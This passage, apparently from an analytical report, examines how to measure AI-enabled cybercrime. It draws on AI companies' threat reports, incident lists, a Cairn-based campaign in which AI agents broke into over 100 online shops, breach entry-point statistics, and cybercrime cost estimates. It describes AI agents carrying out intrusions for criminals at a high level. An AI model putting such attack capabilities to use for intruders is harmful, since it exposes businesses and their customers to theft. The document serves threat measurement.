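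Talos and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much skill matters when attackers use AI. Biasini reports that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with it. Novices produced malicious programs that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them, while experts built very capable ones. But *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports only a small difference in the number of techniques covered, with Anthropic's least skilled users averaging about 16 and its most skilled about 20.

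Both findings can be true because they measure different things. A novice can ask for help with 16 techniques and get poor results from all of them. The Talos finding is more relevant to harm, since victims lose money to programs that work. But it relies on researchers' judgment of a collection of logs, and the article's main findings don't give the collection's size. The collection also includes only people who were careless enough to leave their logs exposed.

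### Threat reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes case studies, which cannot be compared with Anthropic's percentages, and its recent ones are mostly about propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons about data centers and tariffs. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale of how far such campaigns spread. Anthropic's study has no comparable measure of results for its 832 accounts. In a simple count of bans, these failed campaigns would count as much as a successful theft.

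In October, OpenAI described a Russian and an Iranian campaign in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russians had set up a fake research center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the center published seemed to be original work by local employees, who apparently did not know who employed them. AI use was certain in this case, but people did much of the work.

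OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the users the company banned, including a scam network apparently in Cambodia, were fitting AI into their existing work, and that more and more of them used several companies' models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports the same about a Chinese propagandist. If two companies each report their part of an operation, a reader may count it twice.

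Google's Mandiant instead uses evidence from victims. Cisco cites its report on a group called UNC1069, which may have used AI to fake a video of the target company's chief executive. This uncertainty is typical of evidence from victims, because investigators rarely see the attackers' prompts.

### A public list of 289 incidents

The security writer Daniel Miessler keeps a public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or credible reports suspect that they did. On 17 November 2026, Miessler's *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) contained 289 entries:

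| Year | Entries | AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

In the 92 cases in the last column, AI carried out at least part of the attack instead of only advising or writing for a person. The AI acted alone in 25 cases and partly under human direction in the other 67.

The list grades its entries by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. It classes 146 as "confirmed", meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator said, with evidence such as recovered prompts, that the attackers used AI. Another 110 are "strong", which usually means that a security firm inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected". Even a confirmed entry doesn't show that AI changed the outcome of the attack.

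Some entries describe attacks that failed, such as the 2024 entries on attempts to impersonate the chief executives of LastPass, WPP and Ferrari. Another five entries for 2024, almost a fifth of the year's total, come from a single OpenAI announcement that February about state-linked hacking groups that used ChatGPT. Several of these entries are better described as attempted misuse than as incidents.

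Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. The site warns that its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up, so the jump from 80 to 177 doesn't show that attacks doubled. The last column is more informative, although 45 percent is probably too high as a share of all AI-assisted attacks, because reporters probably prefer stories in which AI acts alone. But they would have preferred such stories in 2024 too, and Miessler found none from that year. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) also counts 154 freely available programs for running AI attacks. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven have links to confirmed breaches.

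Other lists are looser about what they include. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor whose entries include *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026). The entry's summary, which the site marks as AI-generated, describes a general trend and names no victim. Anyone who adds up such entries is partly counting articles about AI crime rather than actual attacks.

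### The campaign against online shops

In the best-known case of the autumn, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. The agents ran on Cairn, a free program that divides a problem among several AI agents and lets them share what they find.

In September, the company Gambit Security found Cairn on a criminal's server. Snorre Fagerland of NorForge, another security company, then searched the internet for Cairn control panels that their owners had left open (*Inside Cairn*, Fagerland, 2026). He found more than 20 that looked criminal and could read their targets, instructions and results. Fourteen of them seemed to belong to one operation, with over 1,100 attack projects between them. The operation sought lasting access to the payment systems of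 online shops, mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia, apparently to make money from them later.

The 1,100 projects are attempts, not victims. The figure of more than 100 companies is in the Reuters story, which Claims Journal reprinted as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). Fagerland's report did not name the victims, so Reuters identified them from the hacker's Cairn records. Those records contain the agents' own reports of whether they succeeded. The Taiwanese news article *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄* (林, 2026) says that Fagerland checked one completed project and found the agents' secret entry page still working on a large parts supplier's website. Some other projects stopped once the agents had confirmed a weakness.

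Several victims gave better confirmation. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had dealt with the incident and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacker had entered a separate site that held only product support pages. Two smaller businesses acknowledged break-ins, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a supplier's site. The others did not reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken.

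The break-ins were real, but nobody outside the operation has individually confirmed most of them, and the harm is unknown. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took the agents about 23 hours, and Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or $50 per success. The campaign targeted more than 1,200 sites, which works out to about $4 per attempt and a success rate of roughly 8 percent. At that price, a criminal can afford many failures. The $50 excludes the cost of turning access to a shop's website into money.

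Another Cairn case has a much higher success rate. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attacks by Chinese-speaking users of the program. Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that they gained access to, or data from, 10 of at least 19 targets. That is up to 53 percent of the targets that investigators know about. If the attackers also tried 100 organizations that don't appear in the evidence, the rate would be 8 percent here too.

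### How doubled detection looks like doubled misuse

The number of accounts that a company bans depends on two things:

bans = accounts that misuse the model × share that the company catches

Outsiders see only the result. Suppose that a company bans 200 accounts in the first half of a year and 400 in the second. At least two invented histories fit:

| | Accounts misusing the model | Share caught | Bans |
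|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second half, if detection doubled | 2,000 | 20% | 400 |
| Second half, if misuse doubled | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |

A company can find out whether misuse doubled or only detection improved by running the same detector over the logs from both halves of the period. If only detection improved, the new detector will find 400 accounts in each half. If misuse doubled, the old detector will find 200 accounts in the first half and 400 in the second. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the logs.

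The problem also affects percentages, including Anthropic's main finding about the mix of accounts, if detection improves more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk users and 1,000 medium-risk users misuse a model in each half-year. In the first half, the company catches 200 low-risk users and 100 medium-risk users, so 33 percent of its bans are medium-risk. It then gets better at spotting work inside live networks. In the second half, it again catches 200 low-risk users but now catches 250 medium-risk users, so the medium-risk share rises to 56 percent. This hypothetical rise matches Anthropic's result exactly, although the users did not change.

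The rise that Anthropic reports probably reflects some real change in how people use AI, because requests for help inside networks grew and Fagerland and Unit 42 found cases by other means. But a reader can't tell how much of the 23-point rise reflects users' behaviour and how much reflects the detectors. Next year's figure will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic has since adjusted its detectors to catch the techniques that go with high scores. That should raise the share of higher-risk accounts even if users behave as before.

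The selection of accounts could also affect the results. The study includes only accounts with detailed evidence, and someone who lets a coding agent work inside a network for hours probably leaves more evidence than someone who asks a chatbot three questions. Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues call the accounts "actors", but a banned user who returns under a new name may appear as two actors.

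### Missing models and missing totals

When criminals run open-weight models themselves, no provider has a record of what they do. The Talos user who moved to an uncensored model may have been one of these criminals. OpenAI notes that China's "cyber special operations" favor Chinese open-weight models that they run themselves. The campaign against online shops appeared to use both Claude Code and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so Anthropic could have seen only part of it. The share of accounts that used Claude inside victims' networks may be low because the most capable intruders avoid models whose owners monitor their use.

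Publicity affects what people look for as well as what they report. Fagerland knew to search for Cairn because of Gambit's report, and he found some two dozen open panels within days. Cairn may be unusually popular among criminals, or its users may be unusually likely to leave their panels unsecured. He saw no obvious signs of espionage on the open panels and supposed that state hackers know how to secure theirs.

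Finally, the records seldom include the number of people who use the models. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they give neither the total number of bans nor the number of Claude users in each half-year. If a company bans 400 of its 10 million users one year and 800 of its 40 million the next, bans have doubled while the rate per user has halved. The number of attackers matters to victims whatever the rate, but the rate would help show whether criminals are taking up AI faster than everyone else.

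According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), IBM found that attackers used AI in one in four data breaches over the past year. That was 56 percent more than in IBM's previous report, which implies about 16 percent then. Because the figure is a share of breaches, studying more breaches would not by itself raise it, but it could rise if people became quicker to suspect AI.

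## How attackers get in, according to breach investigations

People who doubt that AI-written exploits will do much harm often argue that criminals rarely need an exploit, because most break-ins start with a stolen password or a deceived employee. Breach investigators can check this because they try to establish the initial access vector, the first method that they know an attacker used to enter a victim's systems. The claim holds up better than headlines in May 2026 suggested, but only under some ways of counting. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that software flaws had overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in the 19-year history of Verizon's annual report, although Verizon itself writes that it has tracked entry points for "a few years now".

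### How Verizon assembles its report

Almost a hundred organizations, including police forces, forensics firms, insurers and government agencies, send Verizon anonymized records of security incidents. Verizon adds its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases, then describes them all in a common vocabulary for who attacked, how, and what they affected. The 2026 edition of its report covers more than 31,000 incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, so its data end more than five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

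More than 22,000 of these incidents were breaches, meaning that someone without permission was confirmed to have obtained data. Attacks that only knock a website offline don't count, nor do attacks on private individuals, although frauds against individuals make up much of the loss reported to the FBI.

The records also leave out attacks that failed. In an appendix to the report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that ransomware's presence in 48 percent of breaches does not mean an organization has a 48 percent chance of suffering it. Similarly, the share of breaches that start with a deceptive email can't show how well such emails work, because three hundred breaches could come from a thousand emails or ten million.

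### One set of breaches, several rankings

The entry-point figures cover about 20,000 breaches, after Verizon sets aside employees' mistakes and misuse of their own access:

| First known step | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation of a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 13% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Pretexting | no separate category | 6% |

Verizon made pretexting a separate entry point this year. It classifies an attack as phishing if the message works without further conversation, and as pretexting if the attacker needs a live exchange, such as a phone call posing as an employee who has lost a password. If the help desk resets the password and the attacker logs in, the case now counts as pretexting, though it might previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the old categories, credential abuse would have been 16 percent, so the new category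 accounts for three of the nine points by which credential abuse fell. Exploitation is the most common entry point under both the old and new categories.

But the claim was about stolen credentials and deception combined. Credential abuse, phishing and pretexting started 35 percent of these breaches, slightly more than the 31 percent that began with the exploitation of software flaws. A year earlier, credential abuse and phishing alone made up 38 percent, against 20 percent for exploitation. Stolen credentials and deception therefore still start more breaches than software flaws do, but by a much smaller margin.

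Counting every step of a breach changes the ranking again. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39 percent of breaches, which puts it first. In two-thirds of those breaches, the intruder got in some other way and used a login later. The share of breaches involving exploitation hardly rises, reaching 32 percent in a slightly different sample, so attackers who exploit a flaw nearly always seem to do it at the start.

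The British Library attack shows how much an attack's category can depend on which evidence survives. Investigators thought the gang had probably used an administrator's login. If that was the earliest step they could establish, a count of first steps would record credential abuse. If they had also found a phishing email, that count would record phishing, while a count of every step would record both the email and the login. If they had instead found evidence of repeated password guesses, the first-step count would still record credential abuse.

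Verizon finds an unintentional human contribution, which it calls the "human element", in 62 percent of breaches. Deception appeared in only 21 percent, so the larger figure is not evidence that deception dominates, though people sometimes cite it that way. The human element's share was 60 percent the year before, and the rise is too small to mean much.

Phone calls and texts may deceive people more often than email does. In simulated attacks on companies' own staff, the median success rate was about 2 percent by phone or text and 1.4 percent by email. But the phone and text figure comes from only 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email, and Verizon acknowledges that the sample is small.

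### Credential leaks before ransomware

Ransomware gangs often buy access to company networks from criminals who specialize in selling it. In the offers that Verizon examined, an ordinary account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. This market limits how much a model that writes exploits helps attackers, because a gang that can't exploit a flaw may be able to buy a login instead. For the same reason, fixing every flaw would not prevent all the breaches that now begin with an exploited flaw.

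Verizon looked for earlier leaks of login details at organizations that ransomware gangs had named as victims. About 73 percent had a leak within the year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before the gang named them. The analysis has no comparison group of organizations that escaped ransomware, so it does not show whether leaks make an attack more likely.

Leaks are so common that many organizations would have had a recent one anyway. Small organizations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, and larger ones had about 20. If seven leaks fall at random over a year, the chance that at least one falls in any given 95-day period is

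1 − (270/365)⁷ ≈ 88%

Real leaks probably cluster, which would lower this figure. Still, if leaks occur at a similar rate in organizations that avoided ransomware, many of those organizations would also have had a leak in the previous 95 days.

The order of events is also uncertain. The 95 days are counted back from the date the gang publicized the victim. The break-in came earlier, so some of the leaks may have happened after the gang was already inside. The leak and the break-in could also share a cause. A company that manages its computers badly may both leak passwords and leave servers unpatched, and the gang may have entered through an unpatched server.

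Criminals trade stolen logins, so leaks very probably cause some ransomware attacks. To estimate how many, researchers would need to compare victims with similar organizations that were not hit, and check whether the intruders used the leaked logins.

### What Mandiant and Cisco found

Mandiant classifies all its cases itself, but they come only from organizations that hired it. Kutscher reports that in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, exploits were the entry point in 32 percent of cases where investigators could identify one. Voice phishing came second with 11 percent, followed by access that another criminal group had already established (10 percent) and stolen credentials (9 percent, down from 16). Email phishing fell from 14 to 6 percent. Summaries of the report disagree about second place because some, such as the one in the trade publication SecurityWeek, call the 11 percent simply "phishing".

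The top figure is almost the same as Verizon's, but the history differs. Exploits have led Kutscher's ranking for six years in a row, since before ChatGPT existed, so Mandiant's reports showed no change at the top in 2025.

The ranking also varies with the kind of attack. In the following table, credential abuse includes guessed passwords where the source reports them, and social engineering combines email and voice deception:

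| Cases | Software flaws | Credential abuse | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | 13% | 22% |
| Mandiant, all cases, 2025 | 32% | 9% | 17% |
| Mandiant, ransomware, 2025 | 27% | 30% | 3% at most |
| Mandiant, cloud services, 2025 | 6% | 16% | 38% |
| Cisco, first quarter of 2026 | 18% | 24% | 35% |

Someone could cite Mandiant's overall figure, or its figure for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where exploits reached 51 percent, to argue that flaws matter most, or cite its cloud cases to argue the opposite. In 30 percent of ransomware cases, another group had already broken in, usually through a compromised website, and then passed the access on. This was the most common entry point in ransomware, but none of these columns includes it.

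More recent quarterly reports from Cisco's Talos group, on the break-ins it helps clients deal with, show how quickly the ranking can reverse. Attackers exploited internet-facing software in under 10 percent of its cases in the second quarter of 2025 and over 60 percent in the third (Cisco Talos, 2025). The share fell to nearly 40 percent in the fourth quarter and 18 percent in the first quarter of 2026, a decline that Cisco Talos (2026) attributes to emergency patches and better detection. By the second quarter of 2026, phishing accounted for over half of the cases with a known entry point (Cisco Talos, 2026).

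Most of the jump in 2025 came from one wave of attacks on Microsoft SharePoint, a program that companies use to share documents. Verizon's reporting period includes the peak of that wave and ends before exploitation declined. Cisco's quarterly samples are also small. Its percentages for the first quarter of 2026 are consistent with a total of about 17 cases, so one more case of exploitation would have raised exploitation's share from 18 to 22 percent.

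These figures are all shares, and a method's share can fall while the number of break-ins using it rises. If exploitation accounts for 20 of the 40 break-ins a company investigates in one quarter and 30 of 100 in the next, its share drops from 50 to 30 percent even though there were ten more cases.

### New sources and missing entry points

Verizon added contributors for the 2026 edition and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and spying campaigns and from ransomware gangs' activity. This could change the ranking even if attackers behaved as before. Suppose last year's collection held 1,000 breaches, of which 200 began with a software flaw and 220 with credential abuse, and this year's is the same except for 160 more victims of a single campaign that exploited one flaw. Exploitation's share would rise from 20 to 31 percent (360 of 1,160), the same increase Verizon reports, and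 credential abuse's share would fall from 22 to 19 percent.

The real change surely has other causes too, but the published figures don't separate them. Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, which covers only random sampling error, not changes in who supplies the data. Verizon also acknowledges that common kinds of breach, particularly ransomware, may be overrepresented because so many records of them are available.

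Verizon says that gangs announce false cases, reposting old breaches and inventing new ones to look more successful. It compared announced victims with payments to known criminal accounts and found that the typical gang had received a payment for only about 9 percent of the victims it named. Verizon thinks this figure is low enough to suggest that many of the announcements are fabricated, though most of the other named victims may have refused to pay.

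Investigators also differ in how they treat breaches whose entry point is unknown. Verizon drops a breach from a calculation when the relevant detail is "unknown" but keeps it when the detail is "other". The four entry points in its ranking add up to 66 percent, which leaves out about a third of the breaches. Some of these began in known but less common ways. Others may be unclear cases, since Verizon says its large "other" group of attack methods consists of hacking and malicious software it couldn't classify. If only the four ranked entry points were counted, exploitation would make up 47 percent.

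Mandiant and Cisco calculate each entry method's share only from cases with a known entry point. Suppose investigators identify the entry point in 70 of 100 break-ins, and 22 of those 70 began with an exploit. They would report 31 percent, but the true share could be anywhere from 22 percent, if none of the other 30 began with an exploit, to 52 percent, if all of them did. The cases with no known entry point probably differ from the rest. For example, network devices keep few records, so an exploit against one is easy to miss, while a deceptive email may still be in the victim's inbox months later.

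Cisco Talos found inadequate logs in 42 percent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 18 percent in the first. In several cases, this kept investigators from establishing how the attacker got in. Part of phishing's rise that quarter could therefore be due to exploits that investigators couldn't identify.

### AI or slow patching?

Commentators disagree about why exploitation moved to the top of Verizon's ranking. Help Net Security blames slow patching and rejects AI as the explanation because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) also blames slow patching, but it quotes Matthew Hartman, an executive at the security company Merlin Group. He says Verizon's report confirms that AI has cut the time from a flaw's discovery to its exploitation from months to hours. The entry-point figures can't confirm this because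 they don't measure that time or attackers' use of AI.

The data are too early to reflect Mythos Preview or later models, but attackers already had useful models in 2025, including the one used to carry out much of the spying campaign that Anthropic reported that November. The timing therefore makes a large AI effect less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Mandiant, whose data run two months longer, also does not attribute the year's breaches directly to AI.

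Slower patching, on its own, seems too small to explain the change. If all other break-ins stayed constant, exploitation could rise from 20 to 31 percent only if the number of breaches through flaws grew by about 80 percent, from 20 for every 80 other breaches to 36. In Verizon's patching data, the share of known exploited flaws still open after 28 days rose from 27 to 35 percent, an increase of only 30 percent. But the typical organization also had 16 such flaws to fix instead of 11, an increase of 45 percent. Multiplying the two gives

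1.30 × 1.45 ≈ 1.89

or about 89 percent more exposure, which would be enough. This is a rough calculation, because it combines different samples and assumes that breaches grow in proportion to exposure.

It suggests that the two explanations are compatible. Organizations fell behind partly because attackers were exploiting more flaws, and AI could have contributed to that increase. To find out whether it did, investigators would need to know who wrote the exploits behind these breaches and whether they used a model. Verizon does not claim to know, and says in its method section that its data can show correlations but that proving causes is best left to randomized trials.

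Mass campaigns and wider data collection probably explain much of the shift. Cisco's figures rose and fell with the SharePoint attacks, while AI models kept improving. Mandiant, which did not add outside contributors as Verizon did, found exploits to be the most common entry point all along. AI may have helped with some of the attacks, but the entry-point data give little reason to think that it caused the shift.

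Phishing's share of Cisco's cases rose in the second quarter of 2026, the first quarter after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is weak evidence against an AI effect, because few criminals could have had access to the model. Verizon's next edition should cover the year to October 2026, including the first weeks of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported. For a fair comparison, Verizon would need to calculate both years' entry points from the same contributors and count each mass campaign separately.

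## Measuring what cybercrime costs

Counting break-ins gives a copied customer list the same weight as a month-long factory shutdown. Putting a price on both lets researchers compare them and include the frauds against individuals that breach investigators leave out. But published figures have differed more than a thousandfold. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, collected claims from about 2009 and 2010 that ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. Bad data explain some of the spread, but people were also counting different things. The lowest figure was for victims' losses and the highest was for criminals' revenue, even though criminals should take in less than victims lose.

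### Four kinds of cost

In February 2011 a report for the British government put the cost of cybercrime to the UK at £27 billion a year, about 1.8 percent of national income. Companies supposedly bore £21 billion of this, mostly through espionage and stolen secrets, and few experts believed it. The Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of researchers to find out what anyone actually knew. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, separated four quantities:

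- Criminal revenue is what the criminals take in, before their expenses.
- Direct losses are what the victim of a particular crime loses, including money, time and distress.
- Indirect losses are what society loses because the crime exists, whether or not a given attempt succeeds.
- Defense costs are what everyone spends on prevention, from spam filters to police.

The cost to society is then

cost to society = direct losses + indirect losses + defense costs

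The sum excludes criminal revenue because victims' direct losses already include the stolen money. Criminal revenue can also be a poor guide to those losses. For example, the gang that wrecked the British Library's servers received no ransom.

Indirect losses are the hardest to estimate. In a 2010 survey, 16 percent of people in the UK said that security worries kept them from banking online. An online customer saves a bank roughly $70 a year, so about ten million people staying away costs banks about $700 million a year. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have had other reasons to stay away. If voice cloning leads people to hang up on their real bank, the resulting cost is also an indirect loss, and no victim will report it.

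The study also sorts crimes by how much computers have changed them. Tax and welfare fraud are traditional crimes that count as "cyber" mainly because people now file the forms online. Card fraud is transitional, an old crime that criminals now commit in new ways. Fake antivirus software is a new crime that could not exist without computers. The yearly figures below add up rows of the study's UK estimates, and the last column divides them by a population of about 63 million:

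| UK, around 2010 | Yearly estimate | Per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud | $13.9 billion | $220 |
| Card fraud, money stolen | $463 million | $7 |
| Card fraud, lost confidence of shoppers and merchants | $2.3 billion | $37 |
| Fake antivirus software | $5 million | 8 cents |
| Defense, clean-up and policing of malicious software | $1.2 billion | $20 |

Transitional fraud costs each citizen a few pounds, euros or dollars a year according to the study's abstract, but a few tens according to its conclusion. Based on the table, the lower figure appears to cover only the stolen money, while the higher one also includes lost confidence.

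Many of these numbers are rough. When the researchers had only a global figure, they usually estimated the UK's portion as 5 percent, its share of the world economy. They admit that they had no real evidence for their $50 million estimate of advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay a small fee to release a large sum that doesn't exist. They refused to print a grand total because people would quote it without the caveats. They also gave no figure for industrial espionage because they had no reliable evidence. Omitting the figure is more honest than inventing one, but a reader who adds up the table counts espionage as zero. By this method, the AI-run spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would have added nothing to direct losses.

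### The same study seven years later

Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. Phones had replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud, but traditional crimes still cost hundreds of dollars per person, payment fraud tens of dollars and new crimes tens of cents. By then, victim surveys had confirmed an earlier guess that about half of all property crime happened online.

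Some crimes had changed a lot. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments, because people were paying for more things electronically. Anyone who looks for an effect of AI in fraud totals will also need to account for growth in electronic payments. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, had become a large crime. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a summary on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, adds that sales of pirated software and patent-infringing drugs had fallen.

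The 2019 study found overall stability partly because its data were old. *Research Redux*, a commentary by the cyber insurer Coalition, points out that the study put ransomware losses at "well over $10 million", using data that ended in 2017. Ransomware gangs were about to hit companies across the UK and US, and claims would run into the billions. Losses of $10 billion a year would come to about $30 per American, which would raise the cost of new crimes from tens of cents to tens of dollars per person. So a careful study missed the most important change in its subject because its data were two years old. A study of AI and fraud that relied on data from 2024 could easily make the same mistake.

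### When defense costs more than theft

In 2010, one botnet (a network of hijacked computers) sent a third of the world's spam and earned its owners about $2.7 million. If other spammers earned at the same rate, all spam brought in about $8 million. The world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019), a talk by one of the researchers, compares about $100 a person in defense costs with 10 cents lost to new cybercrimes. The 2019 paper estimates defense costs in the tens of dollars a person, which is still far more than the amount stolen.

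Defense can cost so much because a spammer pays almost nothing to send another million messages, while every mailbox needs a filter. The owner of a hijacked computer doesn't pay for the harm it does to others, so they have little reason to clean it. Criminals often live where the victims' police can't reach them. Anderson and colleagues concluded in both studies that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals.

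The figures support the second half of that advice better than the first. Theft may be small because the defenses work. If criminals would steal $5 billion a year from undefended people, and $1 billion of defenses cuts this to $100 million, defense costs ten times as much as the remaining theft but saves society a net $3.9 billion. To show that people spend too much on defense, researchers would have to estimate how much theft the last million dollars of spending prevents, which they can't work out from the ratio of total defense spending to total theft.

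Harm from AI could appear first as the cost of defense. In the spring of 2026, companies paid to search their own code with Claude Mythos Preview and fix the flaws they found, before most criminals could have had access to the model. Anderson and colleagues report that even in 2012, developing one patch for critical software could cost up to $1 million. Each time Google updated the core of its employees' workstations, it lost more than $1 million in work restarting the machines.

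In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for urgent investment because AI can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses (*Cyber chief*, 2026). Woollacott (2026) reports in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that operators of critical infrastructure need to invest much more. No victim would report this spending to the FBI, so loss statistics could stay flat even while AI imposed large costs.

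AI would account for only part of the new security spending. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed, so some of the spending is overdue maintenance. AI may also make defense cheaper. Researchers could begin to separate these effects by asking the same companies each year how much they spent on security and why the amount changed.

### How one answer adds $10 billion

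To estimate fraud losses, researchers often ask a sample of people what they lost and scale up the answers:

estimated loss = (population / respondents) × sum of reported losses

In a survey of 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. Florêncio and Herley point out that one person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds

200,000 × $50,000 = $10 billion

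Underreporting does little to offset this. A victim who forgets a $500 loss lowers the estimate by only $100 million, so it would take 100 such victims to cancel out the one false claim. If the crime affects 2 percent of people, the sample contains only about 20 victims.

The US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft in 2006 and excluded two answers, one because it wasn't identity theft and the other because it didn't fit the record. Those answers would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of $15.6 billion in losses. The Commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so losses seem to have fallen by two-thirds and then more than tripled. With the two answers included, the 2006 estimate would have been about $53 billion, and the estimates would not have shown a drop.

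Surveys of rare crimes have two more problems. If 1 percent of people are victims and another 1 percent falsely say they are, up to half of the reports could be false. Victims may also be more willing to respond than other people. If they are five times as likely to take part, a rare crime will look about five times as common as it is.

Florêncio and Herley conclude that the cybercrime surveys they examined should not be trusted at all. This seems right for dollar totals, but surveys can count victims much more accurately than they can measure losses. The false claim of $50,000 would raise the measured share of victims only from 2.0 to 2.1 percent. A large survey repeated every year with the same questions could therefore show whether AI is increasing the rate of a common fraud, even if its estimate of losses is useless.

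### Means, medians and totals

Surveys can also come out far too low, because cybercrime losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large losses make up much of the total. In an older set of FBI complaints that Florêncio and Herley cite, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median, the loss of the victim in the middle, was $575. They model such losses with a Pareto distribution, which economists use for wealth. The share W of all losses that falls on the top fraction P of victims is

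W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

where a lower α means that losses are more concentrated. For US wealth α is about 2.32, and the richest 1 percent hold about a third of the total. For the FBI complaints α is about 2.05, which gives

W = 0.01^(0.05/1.05) ≈ 0.80

so 1 percent of victims bear about 80 percent of the losses. A survey with 20 victims has an 82 percent chance of including nobody from that group. Most such surveys will then underestimate losses badly, and the rest will usually overestimate them.

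Heavy tails also let different summaries of the same crimes move in different directions. In this invented example, every victim loses $500, except for one company that loses $5 million in the first year:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total loss | $5.5 million | $1 million |
| Mean loss | $5,500 | $500 |
| Median loss | $500 | $500 |

A newspaper could truthfully report either that losses fell by 82 percent or that the number of victims doubled. If AI mostly helps small-time fraudsters, the number of victims will rise noticeably long before total losses do. If it helps one gang shut down a car maker, total losses will jump but the median loss won't change. Agencies should publish the number of victims, the median loss and the total loss, and list the largest events separately. Florêncio and Herley advise readers to discard any estimate that comes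 without a median or some other measure of concentration.

### Five sources of loss data

| Source | Who is missing | Delay | Comparison across years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to police | Victims who don't notice or don't report | Up to 15 months for the FBI's annual total | Poor if willingness to report changes |
| Surveys of victims | Companies, in household surveys; most very large losses | Months to years | Good for numbers of victims if the questions stay the same |
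| Insurance claims | The uninsured, and losses the policy excludes | Weeks for the first claims, longer for the full cost | Needs adjustment for who buys insurance and on what terms |
| Ransoms traced on blockchains | Victims who don't pay, and payments nobody has identified | Payments are visible at once, but identifying them takes longer | Recent totals may still rise |
| Estimates for single large events | Everyone hit by smaller attacks | About two months in the best-known case | Poor, because there are few events |

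The FBI's figures for business email compromise, which Clayton lists, show how hard complaints are to interpret. Between 2014 and 2015 the number of complaints more than tripled, from 2,417 to 7,837, but reported losses rose only from $226 million to $246 million. Criminals may have moved to smaller targets, or more small victims may have learned where to complain. By 2018 reported losses had reached $1.3 billion, a fivefold rise that is harder to explain by changes in reporting alone.

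Surveys reach victims who never complained, but comparisons between countries are unreliable. Clayton cites an Australian survey that suggests losses of hundreds of dollars per person a year, and a project covering six European countries that found about €10. Australians probably don't lose that much more than Europeans. Clayton blames inconsistent questions and methods for the gap.

Insurance claims are useful evidence because someone with money at stake checks them, but a count of paid claims misses real losses that insurers refuse to cover. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million for damage from NotPetya, a destructive program that a state released in 2017. By 2019 its insurer had refused to pay, arguing in part that the attack was an act of war. Claims also lag attacks. In early November 2026, Coalition said that claims from newly exploited flaws in PHP, a language that many websites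 run on, had not yet arrived in large numbers and would take weeks to follow the exploits.

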